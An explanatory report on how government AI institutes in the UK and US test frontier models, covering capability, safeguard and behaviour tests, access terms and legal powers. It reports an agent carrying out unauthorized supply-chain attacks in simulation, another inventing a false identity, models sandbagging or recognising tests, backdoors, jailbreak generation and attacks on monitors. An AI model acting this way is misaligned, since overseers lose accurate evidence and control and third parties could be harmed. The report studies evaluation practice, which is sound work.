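# How government AI safety institutes test frontier models, and what their tests can and cannot show

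## What a government evaluator measures

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for abilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm. These include breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and evading human control. The best known evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has been renamed twice, and since autumn 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both rely on developers' cooperation to test a model before its release.

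### Why states wanted testers of their own

When Britain set up its institute in November 2023, most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that laid out the plan, repeatedly raises this problem. Developers' tests also followed no common standard, and developers have a financial interest in the results that a government tester does not.

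The other reason was that judging whether a model would help an attacker requires knowing what real attackers can already do and where they get stuck, and much of that is secret. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, says that a detailed account of how an ability would turn into harm often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might use it. This is easier to defend than the UK Government's claim that only governments can run tests on matters of national security, which is too strong if taken literally, since developers also test for misuse.

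According to the founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not make release decisions, and does not declare any system safe. A year later, AISI still thought the science was not mature enough for tests to certify a system as safe. Its tests provide evidence, and others must decide how to act on it.

### Three questions, three set-ups

A tester can measure what a model is able to do (capability), how well its protections hold (safeguards), or what it does without being asked (behaviour, which researchers also call propensity). These are easy to confuse because a single test can provide evidence about all three. If a model breaks into a server, it had the skill to do so and no safeguard stopped it. If nobody told it to break in, the test is also evidence about its behaviour.

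AISI published work on each question in 2026. In April it measured how far a new model could get through a simulated corporate network. In February it described an automated way to generate jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) against the best-defended systems. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) that its testers had not authorized.

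Capability tests and safeguard tests need different set-ups, and two settings matter most. The first is whether the developer's classifiers are on. A classifier is a separate filter that runs alongside the model to block dangerous requests or answers. For example, if a user asks for code to break into a hospital's server, the classifier stops the request before the model replies. Classifiers need to be off in a capability test, because otherwise the testers can't tell whether a low score means that the model could not do the task or that the filter blocked it. A safeguard test needs them on, since the testers are trying to get past them.

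Evaluators also choose whether the model has internet access during a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a best-practice guide from NAAIMES, an international network of these institutes, recommends cutting the connection wherever the task does not need it, because models sometimes search for the answers online. It also recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice by the purpose of the test.

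| Question | Classifiers | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can the model do? | Off, so that a refusal does not pass for inability | Off, unless the task needs it |
| Safeguards: how well do the protections hold? | On, because they are the target | Off; the attack arrives through the prompts |
| Behaviour: what does the model do unasked? | On or off, to match the use that testers want to predict | Simulated, so that a harmful act reaches nobody |

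Testers depart from these defaults. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its cyber tests as running under "deliberately permissive conditions", with the open internet available and some safety filters off. This removes limits that ordinary users face and makes the test more like the situation of a determined attacker, who would have an internet connection and would try to get round the filters. It also lets an agent reach real people. An unsanctioned action is one outside the scope that the testers intended. When one happens in a capability test, it is hard to interpret as evidence about the agent's behaviour, because nobody chose the conditions to study that.

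### The parts of a test

Most of the vocabulary comes from tests of hacking. These tests usually examine an agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, a model with a command line and a network address can scan the machines, read the results and choose its next command. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten runs at one simulated network, and it reached the end in three.

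The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task. The testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, somewhere in a target computer, and the agent passes if it retrieves it, for example by cracking a badly encrypted file. AISI uses this format often, partly because a computer can score it. But each task tests a narrow skill, and a real attack combines many, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising and measuring whole attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range that Mythos Preview finished, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

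A token budget caps how many tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the model may read and write during a run. The cap on that range was 100 million tokens. A run ends when it reaches the cap, even if the agent is still making progress.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI lists several methods: rewording the prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. For example, if an agent repeatedly fails to keep track of which machines it has scanned, a tester might add a file for notes and run the test again.

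A test artefact is a feature of a result that comes from how the test was built, not from the model. For example, in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the records of two agents on 79 hacking tasks for signs of faults in the test machines, such as missing or incorrect files. They found such signs in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may well be too low.

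### Why a failure proves less than a success

If an agent breaks into the test network and the success is genuine, it can break into that network with the tools, budget and defences used in the test, and later findings will not change that. If it fails, the model may lack the skill, but the failure could also be due to a confusing prompt, too small a budget, a missing tool, a corrupt file, interference from a filter, or bad luck.

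A model's success rate depends on its configuration, which includes the prompt, the tools, the budget and the filters. Testers try a few configurations and report the best result. An untried configuration might do much better, so, leaving chance aside, a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more testing of the present kind cannot produce an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

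A test can greatly underestimate what a model can do. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (bugs in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory). Another team, Project Naptime, then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Chance adds to the difficulty. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five will fail ten runs in a row about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Mixed results are common in practice. Seah and colleagues gave their two agents ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks, and one agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, the other in 39.

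When testers fail to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, that can be some evidence that people won't be able to misuse it, as Barnett and Thiergart allow. The testers only have to find more than an attacker would, and they start with an advantage because they can turn off the filters and retrain the model. If they still fail, an amateur using the public version probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard, especially against a hostile state, and the testers lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. The testers' failure is also little evidence that a model acting on its own would be safe, because it might use abilities that no tester had found, or fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

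It helps to know whether a larger token budget was still raising the success rate when the test stopped. One agent tested by Seah and colleagues hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder set of tasks, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate because the agent was wasting tokens. By contrast, AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still climbing at 100 million tokens and expected it to keep climbing. A failure is better evidence of a limit on the agent's ability if extra tokens have stopped helping. Even then, the evidence applies to only one scaffold, and a different scaffold can change the result, as the GPT-4 Turbo case shows.

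In April, the same model could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A test result therefore applies to a particular version and date, as well as to a particular set-up. Because the checkpoint had changed, the later success is not clear evidence that the April version had a hidden ability.

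Successes also have limits as evidence. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. The range had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model could do against a well-defended company. Scores also come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later report. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final measurement. A model that succeeds by finding the solution file in the test environment has not shown the skill being tested either.

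Tests of safeguards and behaviour have a similar asymmetry. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. One harmful act in a staged situation is evidence of a bad tendency, but a model may behave well only because it recognised the test. Seah and colleagues found hints of this in their English-language tasks, where in at least seven cases an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. In one case, the agent made up a false identity for an official application and added a warning to use "such simulations" responsibly.

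### The international network and its joint exercise

Every institute that tests models faces problems like these, which is the main reason for them to work together. Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the NAAIMES of the guide) in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", and the network's stated focus moved to the science of measurement.

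Several of the figures above come from an exercise on testing agents, which was the network's largest joint project when its members reported it. AISI announced the exercise in July 2025, and nine of the ten members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the cyber tests used the US centre's implementation of one of the benchmarks. Seah and colleagues identified the models by letter instead of name and said that scores were not the main point. They wanted to learn how to test agents, so the exercise does not show which model is more dangerous.

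Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which was run in nine languages. The agents used imitation tools. A payment tool, for instance, returned a plausible message but moved no money. This prevented real harm but made the tests less realistic. An imitation search tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, did not accept GitHub's ordinary search syntax, but agents tended to revert to it. Two language models also graded the agents' work. They disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader, usually by being too lenient. This may be the most useful figure from the exercise, because large-scale testing relies heavily on automatic grading.

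Britain led the cyber half, which tested two openly released models on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect, while the choice of task set mattered most. Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings on a few tasks first, setting the token budget beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task is solvable. They tested only two models and the margins of error were wide, so they do not claim that the results hold for stronger systems.

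NAAIMES's July 2026 guide is the network's first attempt at agreed practice, and it covers the easier kinds of testing. It deals mainly with automatically graded capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, propensity and agents, though it notes that much of its advice also applies to agents. After the members met in Seoul that month, AISI promised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that agents would get particular attention in the next round.

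## The UK AI Security Institute: a wide mandate without power to compel

AISI, the network's coordinator, is allowed to study almost any serious risk from advanced AI. But no law gives it a right to access unreleased models, so before a release it can test only what the developer agrees to share.

### The mandate from 2023 to 2026

In its founding paper, the UK Government gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team, and its jobs were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Companies would share information voluntarily.

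Ministers chose four areas for the early tests: misuse, such as help with hacking, disinformation or weapons; harm to society, including biased answers and lost trust in institutions; the strength of safeguards and security; and loss of control, for example when a system deceives its operators or copies itself to other computers. The remit covered openly released models as well as those that companies keep on their own servers.

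The government renamed the institute in February 2025, without giving it new legal power, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been part of its early work. In one test that the AI Safety Institute (2024) described, a chatbot advised a teenager who liked French and history to become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13% if they were less affluent. AISI's later publications deal more with crime, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This shift began before the renaming, since AISI had added criminal misuse to its societal impacts team's work by October 2024. It still studies some effects on ordinary users, such as whether chatbots misinform voters.

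AISI's place in government has become less clear. At the end of November 2026, its website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But that September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had addressed its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to the minister for AI at the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

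### What it tests, and with what resources

AISI's work now falls mainly into five areas:

- Hacking. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began in 2025 to complete tasks that normally take a person with ten years' experience. In 2023 they had managed only tasks for an apprentice with less than a year's.
- Chemistry and biology. An early study found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In October 2026 AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it seems to.
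- Autonomy. Models can complete software tasks that take a person an hour in more than 40% of attempts, up from under 5% in late 2023. AISI also tests whether agents can copy themselves to other computers or break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run them.
- Safeguards. In 2023 the institute's testers got past models' protections immediately with basic prompts. By 2026 AISI was also attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own models.
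- Influence on people. AISI published a large study of how chatbots persuade in the journal *Science* in December 2025. In 2026 it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks.

AISI cannot test every model. In 2024 it chose which ones to test by estimated risk, based partly on how much computing power went into training and how many people would be able to use the model. It publishes only some of its results, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare a model for the test.

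Its size is harder to establish. The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 technical staff that May. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a Transformer article from July 2026, puts its staff at more than three times the US centre's and its funding at almost six times. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story from 30 November carried by WSOC-TV, puts its funding at eight times the US centre's allocation of about $10 million a year, which would be about $80 million. The government's latest announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not give the institute's share. It lists another £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but that money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

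### What access rests on

At the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain launched the institute, leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models. The promise had no legal force, and some developers soon failed to keep it. A report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, found that the institute had been unable to get some models for testing before release. The developers had broken no law, so the obvious penalty was publicity. The committee's chair asked the next government to name them in a statement that WiredGov carried in May 2024.

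Cooperation then improved. In late 2024 AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By April 2026 AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards.

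These agreements are known to give AISI valuable access to early versions of models and to versions with many of the public restrictions removed. In 2025, for example, it tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes the testing with fewer restrictions, which includes switching classifiers off.

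The agreements are not known to give AISI the model's weights. Without the weights, it has to test through a connection that the developer controls and can close. The agreements are also not known to guarantee that AISI can see the training data, which would help testers guess what a model might have learned, or the developer's internal rules, such as which employees may use an unreleased model and what test result would stop a release. They are not known to set a minimum testing time either.

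AISI also cannot block or delay a release, even if the developer disagrees with it about how serious a flaw is, and it does not warrant that the findings it gives developers are accurate. The findings can still be useful, and a developer may well fix a flaw that AISI has shown it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the findings as part of daily work with companies and national security partners.

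### How much an outside evaluator can see

The terms of access affect how likely testers are to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or to report a danger that is absent or smaller than they think (a false positive). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels of access.

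| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers; sometimes switch classifiers off | Minimal, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model | Testers may never find the prompt that reveals a danger |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see some of its internal activity | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Some hidden behaviour stays out of reach, and the risk of leaks grows |
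| AL3, "white-box" | Also read and change the model's internal states and test its classifiers separately | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | The greatest risk that secrets leak |

At AL1, evaluators have to guess which prompts will bring out an ability, because there are far too many to try them all. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Tests that leave out the phrase will not detect the backdoor.

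Grey-box access reduces this problem in two ways. First, evaluators can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. If a model does badly on questions about laboratory methods but does well after brief training, it probably had most of the knowledge already. Second, evaluators can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which makes rare answers easier to detect. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, evaluators who only read its answers have about a 90% chance of missing it in a hundred tries. Evaluators who see the probabilities can directly estimate how likely that answer is.

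With white-box access, evaluators can, for example, look for patterns inside the model that are associated with lying, or change its internal states to bring out behaviour that no prompt had revealed. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate results.

False positives depend more on whether testers know how the developer will deploy the model and have time to repeat surprising results. Testers might overstate the danger of a model that used certain tools to plan an attack, because nobody told them the public product would not have those tools. A grading fault might also make a wrong answer look right, and the testers might have no time to run the test again.

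One kind of access cannot fully replace another. A backdoor is very hard to find with prompts alone, even if the evaluators have the whole training set, and deep access helps a team little if it lacks the time to use it. More access also creates more risks for the developer. A model's output probabilities can reveal its size and design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in a classifier would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, logging what evaluators do, or having them work on site.

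Their argument is plausible, but it rests on published test reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not run the same evaluation at all three levels and count the mistakes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

On this scale, access to an early version of a model, or to one with its classifiers disabled, still counts as black-box access, the lowest level. AISI's known access is therefore at the lowest level, though generous for that level. AISI may sometimes have deeper access, since it lists fine-tuning among its methods and has tested companies' internal monitors, but it is not known which developers allow fine-tuning before release.

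Time may be the tighter limit. In 2024 AISI estimated that its automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. It estimated one to two weeks for tests with hand-designed attacks, and several weeks for the deepest tests, which use teams of experts and sometimes studies of human volunteers. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's estimates, that was enough time to run automated tests and little else, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

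### The European Commission's legal power

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives the European Commission a legal right of access to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the class that includes frontier models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

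The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

A provider that intentionally or negligently withholds access faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Articles 92 and 101 have applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike AISI, the Commission can also act on what it finds. Article 93 lets it request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that does not comply faces the same fines. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet.

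The Act is less suited to early testing because it applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, and it is less certain that the Commission could demand one still in development. A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days, about four times what AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code defines "appropriate" only loosely, as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but their reading does not bind the Commission.

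### Goodwill or law

The case for voluntary access is that AISI can start testing as soon as a developer agrees, and that the developer has less reason to hide problems from a tester that cannot punish it. Some evidence suggests that this works. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found. But the US centre also depends on voluntary agreements, so voluntary access alone cannot explain AISI's record. AISI's larger staff and budget probably matter too.

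AISI's main weakness is that it can lose access to models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI highly effective but warn that its work, which centres on getting the most advanced models before release, has been under threat. Two episodes in 2026 support this warning.

In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved US organizations. The order showed how fast a foreign government can close off a model, though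 it applied to foreign users generally, not AISI in particular.

The second episode directly involved British testers. In September, news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from them until a US review was complete. That month AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but he also said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

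A British law would not have solved either problem. If the US government forbids a company from sharing a model abroad, a British order to hand it over only forces the company to choose which government to disobey. The EU's power has the same limit. A legal power would help more when the company itself refuses access, as some did in 2024, or allows too little time for testing.

Dependence on goodwill might also discourage AISI from criticising developers, since it needs their cooperation to test their next models. There is little evidence on this. AISI has published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers, including its report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. However, it publishes only a selection of its results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has withheld or softened others. Developers can also influence what other evaluators publish. At a parliamentary hearing on 30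 November, Byrne (2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*) complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of one evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, has made the fullest case for a change in the law. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The report identifies ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models.

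The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI to handle enforcement. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept. This might preserve some of the trust between AISI and developers, though developers would probably be more guarded if AISI's findings could lead to a ban. The committee also concedes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

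Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and an independent regulator in September, and OpenAI has also asked governments for mandatory safety requirements. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich companies can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than their smaller rivals, so OpenAI's support is partly self-interested.

MPs have also complained about AISI's own openness. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had received confirmation only that week. The date AISI offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

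### No new powers by the end of 2026

AISI has not asked for legal powers over developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work out good practice with developers and others, which could later inform formal technical standards. Parliament could eventually pass a law making such standards binding.

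In the same paper, AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that some risks now arise while a company is still developing a model. This is a further limit of the present agreements, because a test shortly before release comes too late to catch a model that causes harm during training or while the company's own staff are using it.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the subject on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. AISI's directors had just written to him about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times quotes their warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

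Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. The checks might involve experts working inside AI companies. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but announced no power to make them accept it. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, Burnham replied that they came partly from his conversations with the leading developers. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. His office did not mention any provision in the bill on access to models.

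Burnham also told MPs that the King had been bringing people together on the subject and that a session at the palace would follow. Stan (2026) reports in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that the King's earlier meeting with AI leaders in Scotland in September produced no commitments. The meeting planned for Buckingham Palace on 4 December could at most produce new promises, because giving AISI the power to demand a model would take legislation.

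## The US centre: voluntary agreements and a halt to public reports

Like AISI, the US centre depends on voluntary agreements, but it has about an eighth of AISI's budget. It stopped publishing its findings during 2026, according to the November Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Three names for much the same job

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes its mission as advancing the science of AI safety with universities and civil-society groups. President Trump revoked the order after he took office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. Its staff expected cuts, and most were on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid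 DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes the institute's survival until March to pushback from Congress, support in the technology industry and the expertise of its staff.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, CAISI kept more or less the same main job of testing models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses and acting as the industry's main contact in government. The larger change was an emphasis on national competition. The Department of Commerce wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help the United States dominate international AI standards.

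Oduro objected that this left little room for the public's concerns, such as discrimination by AI systems. But she recalls that NIST had planned a working group on society and technology in 2023 and then changed it to one on safety and security. The focus therefore began to narrow before the name changed, as it did at AISI.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre's name then changed again, from CAISI to CAISSI, but the centre still tests the same kind of system. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 tasks on foreign regulation and standards almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

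Under this description, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. The description does not include loss of control, one of the four areas that British ministers chose for AISI in 2023.

### What developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* describes the agreements as allowing the institute to test the companies' models before release. Elon Musk's xAI had also signed one by March 2025.

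In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, Trump's 2025 policy document. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards, and related research. They are not known to guarantee a minimum testing time or access to a model's weights.

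CAISI's test reports give a better idea of the access it gets in practice. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with three closed American ones (models whose developers keep the weights private): Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the capability tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards, including classifiers, turned off, but kept the refusals they had learned in training. CAISI reached these models through a cloud service, so it had only black-box access on the scale of Charnock and colleagues, the same level that AISI is known to have.

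CAISI could examine the Chinese model GLM-5.2 more closely because its developer, Z.ai, had published the weights. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. A US government tester can therefore retrain a Chinese model or inspect its internal states without asking anyone, but needs a company's permission to do the same with an American one. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed, though the published weights would have allowed it.

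### Joint tests with Britain

The US and UK institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share access, research and staff. They published reports on two closed American models later that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and o1 in December, according to UK AISI.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a small selection of cyber tests.

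One was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each milestone, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had finished in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

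| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network in one of ten attempts, under the same token cap as Mythos Preview. The best American models finished it in six or seven. As in April, the network had no active defenders.

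The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, while Kimi K3 ran with whatever protections it had. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably don't explain its lower scores. However, the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, and a weaker model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

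The Decoder suggests that the gap may come from how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused the company of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking, and a model trained on them would be weaker at hacking than at general knowledge or programming. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model whose developer had spent less effort on hacking.

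CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method from exam marking called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the two values together from all the results. On its charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. The method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If a model is good at writing exploits and poor at navigating a network, its position depends on which tasks it took. Kimi K3's position comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the others. AISI planned to run its usual cyber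 tests on the model once its weights were released.

### Which models the public reports cover

After 2024, the centre's known public evaluations of particular models all concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, or soon could.

| Date | Model under evaluation | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (with the UK) | No |
| December 2024 | o1 (with the UK) | No |
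| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes |
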